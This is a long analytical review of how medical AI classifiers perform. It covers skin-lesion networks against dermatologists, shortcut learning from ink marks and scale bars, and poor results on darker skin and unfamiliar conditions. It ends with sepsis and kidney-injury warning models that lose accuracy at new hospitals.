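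The readers had done far better on the photographs than on the dermoscopic images, although dermoscopy improves on the naked eye in a clinic. Brinker and colleagues conclude that performance depends largely on which images a test contains. Of the 157 dermoscopy readers, 127 would have reassured the patient with one particular melanoma, and 156 would have biopsied one mole that a pathologist had found harmless. Experience made little difference to how well readers told the lesions apart. Those with more than 12 years of practice ordered fewer biopsies, with a sensitivity of 73.0% and a specificity of 62.8%, compared with 76.0% and 56.5% for those with two years or less.

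A later German study, *Deep neural networks are superior to dermatologists* (2019), addressed the weak labels by using only images with biopsy results. The researchers trained a network on 4,204 images and tested it on another 804, half of them melanomas. Dermatologists from nine university hospitals, who knew that half the lesions were melanomas, reached a sensitivity of 67.2% and a specificity of 62.2%. The network reached 82.3% and 77.9%. Because it was ahead on both measures, its lead did not depend on choosing a threshold to match the dermatologists' sensitivity or specificity.

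### 511 readers and 139 algorithms

A test with only melanomas and moles leaves out much of what a dermatologist sees. *Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms* (Tschandl, Codella and colleagues, 2019) describes an open contest with seven categories of pigmented lesion, most of them benign. The organisers supplied a training database of more than 10,000 images, and 77 laboratories entered 139 algorithms. Each human reader received batches of 30 images from the test set of 1,511.

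Just over half of the 511 readers were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were residents or general practitioners, according to Fryman (2019), in *Physicians Versus Machine-Learning Algorithms in Classifying Pigmented Skin Lesions*. The readers had no information about the patient. The 27 experts with more than ten years of experience averaged 18.78 correct diagnoses out of 30, against 25.43 for the three best algorithms (HospiMedica International, *AI Outperforms Humans in Diagnosis of Skin Lesions*, 2019).

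The doctors scored 63% and the algorithms 85%, a wider gap than in the two-way tests, but these scores measure something different. Mistaking one harmless growth for another lowers the score as much as missing a melanoma, although only the second mistake endangers the patient. The algorithms were also trained on the contest's seven categories, so they had more practice at this sorting task than doctors, whose daily decision is whether to operate.

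Some of the test images came from centres that had supplied none of the training images, so part of the contest was an external validation. The algorithms were significantly less accurate on these images, and their lead over the experts shrank. Tschandl and colleagues named this as a possible limitation in *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of skin lesions is superior to humans* (Medical University of Vienna) and called for more research. Their concern was justified. In a later test on images closer to clinical reality, reported in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models*, the best algorithm averaged 58.8% correct across the categories, compared with 82.0% in an earlier benchmark.

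### How the comparison decides the winner

*Man against machine reloaded* (Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, 2020) reports enough detail to show how much the result depends on the threshold and on the readers' task. The study compared Moleanalyzer Pro, a commercial network descended from the 2018 one, with 96 dermatologists. Haenssle had helped develop the prototype and had received honoraria or travel expenses from companies including the manufacturer. The 100 cases included moles, melanomas, other skin cancers and other benign growths. Biopsies confirmed all the cancers and three-quarters of the benign lesions. The other benign lesions showed nothing suspicious over at least two years of follow-up.

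The dermatologists first saw only a dermoscopic image, then also received a close-up photograph and the patient's age, sex and lesion site. Each time, they gave a diagnosis (malignant or benign) and a treatment decision. The network processed only the dermoscopic image.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, image only, diagnosis | 83.8% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Dermatologists, image only, treatment decision | 89.0% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
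| Dermatologists, more information, diagnosis | 90.6% | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Dermatologists, more information, treatment decision | 94.1% | 80.4% | 85.9% |
| Network at the manufacturer's threshold | 95.0% | 76.7% | 84.0% |

At the manufacturer's threshold, the network was more accurate than the dermatologists' diagnoses from the image alone, as accurate as their treatment decisions from the same image, and less accurate than the dermatologists once they had more information. Haenssle and colleagues also used a separate set of 400 images to adjust the network's threshold to the dermatologists' specificity of 80.4%. Its sensitivity was still 95.0%, about the same as that of their best treatment decisions and higher than the 90.6% of their better-informed diagnoses. Whether the network outperformed those diagnoses therefore depends on the measure and threshold used.

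The 96 dermatologists' results also varied with experience. With the extra information, the experts' treatment decisions had a sensitivity of 94.8% and a specificity of 84.4%, compared with 92.9% and 74.7% for the beginners. At its usual threshold, the network was about as sensitive as the experts but raised more false alarms. It did slightly better than the beginners on both measures.

Several of these differences are statistically significant, but the test treated the network's score as exact. The network's 95% corresponds to about 38 of 40 cancers, and its confidence interval, 83.5% to 98.6%, includes the 89.0% it supposedly beat. The network and the dermatologists judged the same lesions, which removes some of the effect of chance, but another 100 cases could still reverse the result.

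A threshold that suits one collection of images may not suit another. On the 1,511 images from Tschandl's contest, the network's AUC was 0.926, slightly higher than the 0.918 in Haenssle's test, but its sensitivity at the manufacturer's threshold was only 84.7%. A clinic has to set the threshold before patients arrive, so it cannot avoid this problem as researchers can, by choosing the matching threshold after seeing the test results.

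### The evidence for specialist-level accuracy

The results remain credible despite these weaknesses. The doctors did not know the diagnoses, and in the strictest studies a pathologist had examined every lesion. Panels grew from about 20 dermatologists to several hundred readers, so the results did not depend on a few unusually weak readers. Research groups using different training images and network designs reached similar conclusions. A systematic review summarised by Physician's Weekly found 19 reader studies published between 2017 and 2021, and in all of them the networks did at least as well as the clinicians.

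That record is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a flaw common to the studies could have contributed to it. Almost all 19 took place in highly artificial conditions, according to the same review. A large panel also helps less than it appears to, because testing 157 readers on 20 melanomas gives a very precise average score but still covers only 20 melanomas. Biopsies make the diagnoses more reliable but limit the cases mostly to moles that had already worried somebody, since doctors rarely remove a mole that looks plainly harmless.

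The studies show that networks of this generation could classify selected single images at least as well as most dermatologists given the same images. This was new in 2017, when Esteva and colleagues claimed it. They compared performance only on images and called for tests in real clinics.

### What the dermatologists could not see

The main objection to these studies is that a single picture deprives dermatologists of the touch, history and view of other moles that they rely on in a clinic, which puts them at a disadvantage against a network trained on single images. HospiMedica International reported that one of the researchers in the Tschandl study made the same point, saying that the computer analyses only an "optical snapshot".

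The second stage of Haenssle's 2018 study tested part of this objection. Four weeks after the first stage, the 58 dermatologists judged the same 100 lesions again, now with close-up photographs and clinical information such as the patient's age and the lesion's position. Their sensitivity rose from 86.6% to 88.9%, which could be due to chance, and their specificity rose from 71.3% to 75.7%. At a sensitivity of 88.9%, the network again had a specificity of 82.5%, still using only the dermoscopic image.

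The extra information therefore reduced the gap in specificity from about 11 points to 7. Averaging the readers could again account for up to about 4 points, so the network's remaining advantage may have been quite small. In the 2020 study, similar information raised the sensitivity of the dermatologists' treatment decisions by 5 points with almost no loss of specificity, which was enough to match the network. Haenssle and colleagues concluded that comparisons based on a single image are inadequate.

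In both studies, the dermatologists still could not touch the lesion, question the patient or look at the rest of the skin, so the second stage gives only a lower limit on what a normal consultation adds. According to an editorial published with the 2018 study and quoted in Oncology News' *Man against machine*, nothing could yet replace a thorough clinical examination.

*Assessment of deep neural networks* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2020) compared an algorithm with 44 dermatologists and with the doctors who had seen the patients in the clinic. The algorithm did about as well as the dermatologists when both had only photographs, but it did much worse than the patients' own doctors. Their first choice of diagnosis was correct in 65.4% of cases, and the algorithm's in 42.6%. These percentages are not comparable with the melanoma results, because naming the exact type of growth is harder than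 deciding whether it is malignant.

Newer networks have since become more accurate than the first generation. EMJ's *Skin Cancer Diagnosis AI Falls Short of Experts* describes a later comparison in which the cases combined close-up photographs, dermoscopic images and patient details. Dermatologists with more than ten years' experience classified 74.2% correctly. PanDerm is a foundation model, a network first trained on a very large and varied collection and then adapted to particular tasks. The version that uses a single type of input classified 72.2% correctly, and the version that combines several types classified 66.3% correctly. A first-generation convolutional network, the kind that had outperformed the panels of 2017 to 2019, classified 56.7% correctly.

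## From 2018: image classifiers retested on altered and unfamiliar photographs

Most of the reader studies tested networks on images much like their training images. In 2018 researchers began altering the images, which showed what the networks had been relying on.

In an early test, reported in a 2018 letter, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues ran a classifier published by Han's group in South Korea on outside photographs, and it performed poorly. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes an algorithm trained mainly on East Asian skin that performed badly on White American patients. Han, Lim and colleagues (2018) replied with *Interpretation of the Outputs of a Deep Learning Model*, a letter on how to read the network's outputs.

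A network may fail on new images because it no longer ranks cancers above harmless growths, or because it still ranks them well but its old threshold for flagging cancer no longer suits the images. Changing the threshold fixes only the second problem. In 2020, a later algorithm from Han and colleagues had an AUC of 0.863 for malignancy, although they acknowledged that they had used only high-quality hospital photographs and that their patients lacked ethnic diversity.

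A test on outside photographs changes the camera, the patients and the mix of diseases at once, so it can't show which change lowered accuracy. The next experiments changed one thing at a time.

### Ink and scale bars

Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with violet surgical ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested a neural network on images of the same 130 lesions with and without ink. The network was approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

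| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped to the lesion | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink cut specificity on the same moles from 84.1% to 45.8%. Cropping the ink away raised specificity to 97.2%, higher than for the unmarked images. Something else in the background may also have been causing false positives, or the network may have worked better with a closer view.

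The AUC hardly fell because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, leaving their order mostly unchanged. This small drop is misleading for a clinic where only some lesions are marked with ink, because a marked mole could rank above an unmarked melanoma.

The usual explanation is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on something that accompanies the label in its training images but is not part of the disease. Suppose doctors had marked 30% of the melanomas and 5% of the moles in a training set with violet ink. Ink is then six times as common on melanomas, so giving a higher melanoma score to any image with ink lowers the training loss. Training therefore strengthens the filters that respond to violet.

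If a mole's appearance alone justifies a 5% probability of melanoma, ink multiplies the odds by six and raises the probability to 24%. With a threshold of 10%, the network flags the mole because of the ink. A lack of ink lowers the odds by about a quarter, so a melanoma whose appearance justifies 12% drops to 9%, and the network misses it. In the hospital that supplied the training images, both adjustments are right on average, so learning them improves the network's results in internal validation. In a hospital that inks every lesion, or none, they make its probabilities wrong.

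Winkler's experiment shows that ink raised the scores, but not how the network came to respond to it. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink marks may have been especially common in the melanoma training images. Another possibility is that violet ink resembles the blue-grey colour of some melanomas.

Scale bars, the small rulers that many dermoscopy cameras add to images, can cause false alarms that resemblance can't easily explain. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added bars from different manufacturers to images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. They tested the commercial network Moleanalyzer Pro, which Haenssle's group had compared with 96 dermatologists. Its specificity without bars was 87.9%. Two of the six bars did no significant harm, but the other four reduced specificity to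 between 43.9% and 0%. At 0%, the network flagged every harmless mole. Sensitivity did not change significantly. Two of the bars also significantly reduced the AUC, one of them to 0.52, which is so close to guessing that changing the threshold would not fix the problem.

### Image defects in the 2019 contest

The public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which many developers use for training, contains many possible shortcuts. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* lists rulers, coloured circles, gel bubbles, black frames and marks drawn by doctors.

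In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (2022), Combalia, Codella and colleagues measured the effect of such features in ISIC's 2019 contest. The organisers supplied 25,331 training images from Vienna and Barcelona, covering eight kinds of lesion. In the main task, 64 teams entered 129 algorithms, which the organisers tested on 8,238 other images.

The 25 best algorithms mistook 9.8% of pen-marked moles for melanoma, slightly more than the 7.6% of unmarked moles. They identified only 53% of the marked melanomas but 71% of the unmarked ones, so pen marks were associated more with missed cancers than with false alarms. The marked and unmarked lesions were different ones, so the ink may not be the cause. Still, Winkler's experiment does not show that every network treats ink as a sign of cancer, because what a network learns about ink depends on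 which of its training images contained ink.

The source of an image may have been a stronger shortcut. In images from one of the Vienna sources, the top algorithms classified 99% of the moles correctly and missed every melanoma. Combalia and colleagues think such differences probably reflect the different proportions of moles and melanomas in each source. If nearly every training image from one camera shows a harmless mole, an algorithm can learn to treat any trace of that camera as evidence that a lesion is harmless. The Vienna source probably included very few melanomas, but the shortcut is dangerous for the patients who have them.

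Unusual-looking lesions also caused errors. The algorithms correctly classified 82% of moles without crust and 35% of moles with crust. They correctly classified 71% of pigmented melanomas and 46% of unpigmented ones, although they labeled many of the unpigmented melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, which would at least have led to a biopsy.

The best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on the Vienna images to 58.8% on the Barcelona images, for more than one reason. Balanced accuracy averages the share correct in each category, so rare diseases count as much as common ones. An unfamiliar hospital does not explain the drop, because Barcelona had supplied training images. The median across all the algorithms fell from 68% to 42%, but only to 49% if diseases missing from the training set are left out, so those diseases account for about 7 of the 26 points. Most of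 the rest presumably comes from Barcelona's more varied images, which the organisers had collected to be closer to clinical practice.

### Diseases missing from the training set

A classifier with eight categories normally divides a total probability of 100% among them, even when a photograph shows a condition that isn't one of the eight. A network never trained on images of eczema can therefore assign a high probability of cancer to a pink patch of eczema, which has more in common with a pink basal cell carcinoma than with a brown mole.

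Combalia and colleagues added scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and other conditions missing from the training data to the test, and asked the teams to assign them to a ninth category. Some teams measured how evenly the network spread its probabilities, treating an even spread as a sign of uncertainty. The most successful team gathered its own training images of healthy skin, warts and cysts. These methods failed, and the top algorithm put only 1.6% of the unfamiliar conditions in the ninth category. The 25 best algorithms classified an average of 47.1% of them as malignant, most often as basal cell carcinoma, the label they gave to 44% of scars.

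Eighteen dermatologists judged a sample of the test images and recognised 26% of the unfamiliar conditions as belonging to none of the eight categories, compared with 6% for the algorithms. Both scores were poor, but this was the only group on which the dermatologists were clearly ahead. On the trained categories, the three best algorithms still detected malignancy better than the average dermatologist. Even so, a clinic that sees a lot of eczema would have many more false alarms than the reader studies implied.

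An unfamiliar type of photograph can have the opposite effect. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* tested a network on dermoscopic images and ordinary close-ups of the same 350 lesions. The network missed 8 of the 106 melanomas on the dermoscopic images and 38 on the close-ups. Its overall sensitivity for cancer fell from 88% to 61%, while its specificity rose from about 69% to 79%. It flagged fewer lesions on the close-ups, both cancerous and benign, so a lower threshold might recover some of the missed cancers. In 2019, a dermoscopy-trained network from Brinker's group had performed as well as dermatologists on close-ups. The group avoided the threshold problem by adjusting the network's threshold after the test to match the dermatologists' sensitivity.

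### Skin tone

None of these tests recorded the patient's skin tone, and few image collections do. Only 2.1% of images carry a skin-type label, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*.

For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford's clinics had biopsied since 2010. They graded skin tone on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale and compared the lightest two types with the darkest two, matching patients as far as possible for diagnosis, age, sex and date of the photograph. Each group had about 49 malignant lesions, including melanomas and other cancers.

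They tested ModelDerm, from Han's group; DeepDerm, a reconstruction of Esteva's network; and a third network trained on HAM10000, the Vienna collection of dermoscopic images. They then fine-tuned the two networks whose weights they had, training them further on some of the Stanford photographs.

| AUC | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM10000 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
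| All Stanford photographs | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Lightest skin | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Darkest skin | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Lightest skin, after fine-tuning | – | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Darkest skin, after fine-tuning | – | 0.74 | 0.77 |

At its original threshold, DeepDerm detected 69% of the cancers on the lightest skin and 23% of those on the darkest. ModelDerm detected 41% and 12%. The third network classified most lesions as benign regardless of skin tone, so its threshold had failed as well as its ability to rank cancers above benign lesions.

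The gap between skin tones is large but is not the main reason for the drop in AUC. Even on the lightest skin, every network scored at least 0.20 below its original result. Clinic staff had typically taken the photographs with a smartphone from about six inches away, whereas the third network had previously processed only dermoscopic images. Rare diseases contributed too. Without them, the AUCs rose to 0.74, 0.64 and 0.71, and ModelDerm's gap between light and dark skin disappeared.

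Three dermatologists who judged the same photographs did better than the networks had before fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.72. Like the networks, they did worse on dark skin, where by majority verdict they caught 59% of the cancers, compared with 72% on light skin. Developers often use verdicts like these as training labels. A network trained on them would learn to classify as benign some of the cancers that dermatologists miss on dark skin, and those errors would count as correct in a test that used the same kind of labels.

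Fine-tuning closed the gap between skin tones. Training methods designed to make DeepDerm fairer had failed to do this without new data. Fine-tuning did not restore the networks' original AUCs. Both the fine-tuning and the test used photographs from Stanford, so it is unknown whether the gap would stay closed at another hospital.

Later studies also found worse performance on darker skin, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* found a pooled AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a test in which ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model since superseded, detected 100% of melanomas on the lightest skin, 29% on intermediate skin and 43% on the darkest. The wide confidence intervals imply that each group contained only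 about five to seven melanomas. The Fitzpatrick scale is another weak point because, as *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out, it was not designed as a general measure of skin tone.

### Which lesions doctors biopsy

Every lesion in the Stanford set had a biopsy, so the set contains few ordinary-looking moles. Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous lesions are overrepresented, and this probably lowered the networks' scores.

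In a hypothetical clinic with 9,900 harmless moles, doctors biopsy the 400 that look worrying. A network correctly classifies as harmless 240 of those 400 and 9,025 of the other 9,500. Its specificity is 94% across all the clinic's harmless moles but 60% in a test limited to the biopsied ones.

Sensitivity, by contrast, is usually overestimated. Suppose the clinic also has 100 melanomas, of which doctors biopsy 90 and overlook 10 that look harmless. If the network flags 86 of the 90 but only 3 of the 10, its true sensitivity is 89%. The test gives 96% because it includes only the biopsied melanomas.

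Brinker's and Combalia's groups added unbiopsied moles. This includes ordinary moles that a biopsy-only test would leave out, but it favours easy cases, so measured specificity can be too high. Combalia and colleagues also excluded borderline growths of pigment cells, which makes the test cleaner and easier but removes the lesions clinics most need help with.

A network trained only on biopsied moles may also never have processed an ordinary one, and could then misclassify it for the same reason that other networks misclassified eczema. The invented network above clears 95% of ordinary moles by assumption, but a real network would have to be tested on them.

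### When pathologists disagree

Pathologists' diagnoses of these growths are less certain than the term "biopsy-proven" suggests. *Scale-Aware Transformers for Diagnosing Melanocytic Lesions* cites false-positive rates of 6% to 17% in readings of suspected melanoma. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology* describes a network that classified microscope images and disagreed with the pathologist on 18% of melanomas and 20% of moles. The paper adds that many such growths fall on a spectrum between mole and melanoma, which a two-way label cannot express.

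Adamson and Welch argued in 2019 that training networks on pathologists' reports could build in overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. A biopsy corrects an ordinary false alarm, but in overdiagnosis the pathologist confirms the melanoma and the patient gets treatment. If pathologists tend to call doubtful early lesions melanoma, a network trained on their reports learns to flag similar lesions, and a fast, cheap network could examine far more skin than doctors do now.

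Accuracy figures can't reveal errors in the pathologists' labels. If 10 of 100 lesions labelled melanoma are really harmless, a network that was right about every lesion would score a sensitivity of 90%, while one that copied the pathologists' mistakes would score 100%. Disagreement among pathologists that doesn't lean towards melanoma lowers both measured sensitivity and specificity, because no network can match labels that are partly random.

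Adamson and Welch proposed having a panel of pathologists assess lesions and putting those they disagreed on in a separate category. Doctors would then know which cases are doubtful, but not which of those lesions are dangerous. To learn that, researchers would have to leave some of them in place and monitor them, which few patients or doctors would accept for a suspected melanoma.

### Broader data and the rejection of poor images

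The obvious remedy for unfamiliar images is to train on more varied ones, but the best evidence for it is indirect. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* compared three models with 652 doctors on 100 cases, and PanDerm's image-only version clearly outperformed a first-generation network. PanDerm had much broader training data but also a newer design, so its advantage can't be attributed to the data alone.

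Despite its advantage, the AI could still miss cancers. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that when the only question was whether a lesion was malignant, the AI had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 and correctly identified 94% to 97% of harmless lesions. Those figures imply a sensitivity of only about 70%. The doctors accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Lowering the AI's threshold for calling a lesion malignant would also reduce missed cancers and increase false alarms.

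Another approach leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its output for the new clinic's mix of diseases. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) explored this in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, for a model moving from telemedicine to other settings. In its simplest form, the adjustment multiplies each disease's probability by the ratio of its frequency in the new clinic to its frequency in the training data, then rescales the probabilities to total 100%. This can correct a network that predicts too many cancers, but not errors caused by ink marks or by diseases the network has no category for.

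Some errors come from the photographs themselves, and in those cases a program could withhold a diagnosis and request a better picture. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, tested how much this might help. They trained five network designs on the 2019 contest images and picked out images that all five got wrong. There were more of these than chance would produce. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, then judged 190 of the images that all five networks got wrong and 80 that all five got right.

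The dermatologists' agreement with the official labels was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the difficult ones, on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Cino and colleagues name image quality as a primary cause and tried three methods of detecting blur automatically. But the dermatologists had trouble with blur or poor quality in only 18 of the 270 images. Even if all 18 were among the difficult ones, rejecting them would leave more than 170 images that were sharp enough to judge but which every network had got wrong.

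Wrong labels may account for some of those. On the difficult images, the dermatologists' agreement with one another was low (0.275) but well above their agreement with the labels. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but this is the pattern to expect if some labels were wrong or some lesions closely resembled a different disease. More training on the same labels could not separate these explanations, but having several pathologists re-examine the tissue could.

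## From 2019: intensive-care warning models at new hospitals

Pathologists can re-examine the tissue when a melanoma label is in doubt, but there is no comparable test for sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Researchers work out from hospital records whether and when a patient developed sepsis, and those records depend partly on what doctors suspected at the time. This makes warning models harder to train and evaluate. Hundreds of US hospitals use such models anyway, so researchers could study them on a large scale.

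The ECMO neural network of Ayers and colleagues made one forecast per patient from the first 48 hours of results. A warning model recalculates the risk every few minutes or hours and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold.

### Kidney injury in US veterans

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors recognise it mainly by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. By the time creatinine rises, the damage is often hard to reverse. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) cites evidence that alerts sent at that point do not help.

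Tomašev and colleagues (2019), in *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury*, therefore tried to predict the injury up to 48 hours ahead. Working at Google's DeepMind, they used the records of 703,782 adults treated by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Their main model was a recurrent network, which at each step (here, every six hours) combines the newest results with numbers carried over from the previous step. Its output can therefore depend on a slow rise in creatinine as well as the latest value.

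In internal validation the AUC was 0.921. The network predicted 55.8% of all episodes and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis, with two false alerts for every true one. But about 94% of the patients were men, and the network predicted a smaller share of episodes in women (44.8%) than in men (56.0%). According to Cao, the VA had not put the network into use, and DeepMind had not released it for others to test.

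Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan therefore rebuilt part of DeepMind's work in a study first published in 2022. The VA's computers could not train large networks efficiently, so the team approximated DeepMind's gradient-boosted trees, a model that sums many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The rebuilt model had an AUC of 0.820, compared with 0.889 for DeepMind's version, perhaps partly because it lacked billing codes. The results below are therefore indirect evidence about the original network.

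| AUC of the rebuilt model | VA women | VA men | Michigan women | Michigan men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kidney injury | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Moderate or severe | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.650 | 0.662 |
| Severe | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Moderate or severe, after retraining | 0.743 | 0.760 | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| Severe, after retraining | 0.691 | 0.828 | 0.855 | 0.886 |

The model predicted kidney injury of any severity better at Michigan than at the VA. But for moderate or severe injury, which doctors most want to catch, its performance fell sharply at Michigan in both sexes. It also overestimated risk there, more so in women. Cao then continued the training on a fifth of the Michigan data, adding only ten trees to the original 160. This corrected most of these problems at Michigan but slightly widened the gap between the sexes at the VA.

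Cao argues that a shortage of women in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because if it were, adding women should have helped at the VA too. The women's age, race, and kidney and heart disease didn't explain the gap either. The model did about as well for Michigan women selected to resemble the VA's in these respects as it did for other Michigan women. In *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, the University of Michigan reports that Cao thinks the likely cause is a difference in how the VA treats men and women.

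The evidence for this is thin. Ten trees fitted to Michigan patients may not improve predictions for women elsewhere, no matter how many of those patients were women. Only 94 women in the whole VA cohort developed severe injury during their stay, which leaves roughly 20 in the test set. The confidence interval for their AUC, 0.65 to 0.77, treats successive readings from the same woman as independent, so it understates the uncertainty.

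A neural network for the same task lost less accuracy when tested at a new hospital. *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks* describes the network, which researchers built and tested at two hospitals of Seoul National University. Its AUC for any kidney injury was 0.88 in internal and 0.84 in external validation, according to the review *Machine learning for acute kidney injury*. Hospitals of one university probably share more practices than unrelated hospitals do. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied six separate US health systems in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*. They found that a loss of accuracy was likely and traced it to risk factors that differed between populations.

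### Sepsis networks across borders

Most recent studies use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in SOFA, a score of organ failure. Researchers infer the suspected infection from antibiotics and a sample of blood or other body fluid. The SOFA rise must occur between 48 hours before the suspicion and 24 hours after it, and researchers count the time of the rise as the onset of sepsis.

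In *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning*, Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021) applied this definition to intensive-care records from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Their network uses self-attention, which weights each earlier hour by its relevance to the current one. They trained a separate copy on each of four databases. To test the network on a database as if it came from a new hospital, they ran the three copies trained on the other databases and took the highest score.

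| | Same database | Other databases |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.847 | 0.761 |
| Alarms that were correct | 39.3% | 29.3% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.7 hours | 1.75 hours |

The lower two rows apply when the network catches 80% of sepsis cases. Moor and colleagues set the share of patients with sepsis at 17%, so among 1,000 patients the network catches 136 of 170 cases in either setting. False alarms rise from about 210 to about 330, though they describe the loss of precision as minor. The final paper, *Predicting sepsis using deep learning across international sites* (2023), covered 136,478 admissions and reported almost the same internal AUC, 0.846, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*.

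A network trained on a single US database transferred worse. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports on a network trained on MIMIC-IV, the database on which SAVE had done badly, and then run on 40,132 stays in eight Berlin intensive-care units. Its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. With the threshold set to catch 80% of cases, patients without sepsis set off 0.55 alarms an hour in Berlin, compared with 0.25 in the US data.

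Some of that fall came from how the US result was measured. Patients without sepsis are usually stable in the hours before they leave intensive care, so it is easy to tell then that they don't have it. When the researchers cut these records off at times matched to the onset of sepsis in other patients, the US result dropped, and the gap between the two countries shrank from 0.17 to 0.11. The definition of sepsis also differed. The Berlin records had no data on cultures, so the researchers used three days of antibiotics as the sign of suspected infection. About a quarter of the US sepsis patients did not have antibiotics for that long.

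Sepsis Watch, a deep model from Duke University, has performed better. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to a community health system and found AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. These patients probably varied more in risk than those in intensive care, which would raise the AUC.

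### The Epic Sepsis Model and clinicians' orders

The best-known failure of external validation was the first Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights rather than a neural network. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, they found an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, which means about seven false alarms for each case the model caught.

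Wong, Currey and colleagues suggested some reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). One was that the model had used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so an alarm based on the prescription comes too late to be much use.

Such a model can still look accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and doctors order a blood culture for 45 of them and for 95 of the other 950. A program that sounds an alarm whenever someone orders a culture has a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 90% and an AUC of 0.90. The culture order is a shortcut, like the ink on a melanoma photograph. The program flags only patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, so the five septic patients nobody suspected get no alarm. At a hospital that takes cultures from everyone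 with a fever, the same program would raise far more false alarms.

The definition of sepsis can reinforce this. The Duke model in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* was trained on records in which a case counted as sepsis only if someone had ordered a blood culture, and Sepsis-3 also depends on doctors having acted. If nobody suspects that a patient has sepsis, the patient's record will show no sepsis, and a correct alarm will count as false.

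A network can still pick up clinicians' decisions from other inputs when treatments are removed. Moor and colleagues left out antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure so that their network would not "merely wait for the clinician to treat sepsis". But they kept how often staff had measured each variable as an input, and found that the pattern of laboratory testing carried useful information. The Berlin study also included flags for missing tests, and warns that these can encode local habits. In DeepMind's kidney work, one of the most important inputs was the billing code for kidney cancer, which Cao suggests may have signalled an operation to remove the kidney.

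### Late alarms that count as early

In a hypothetical case, a doctor suspects an infection at 8:00 and orders cultures and antibiotics. The model raises an alarm at 10:00, and the patient's SOFA score rises at 13:00. Under Sepsis-3, the onset is 13:00, so a study would credit the model with three hours' warning, although the doctor acted two hours before the alarm.

Wong and colleagues checked for this in the revised model that Epic released in 2022. The model uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. It still takes medication and procedures as inputs, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems as they happened, with the old version running silently alongside the new one.

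| Range across four health systems | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

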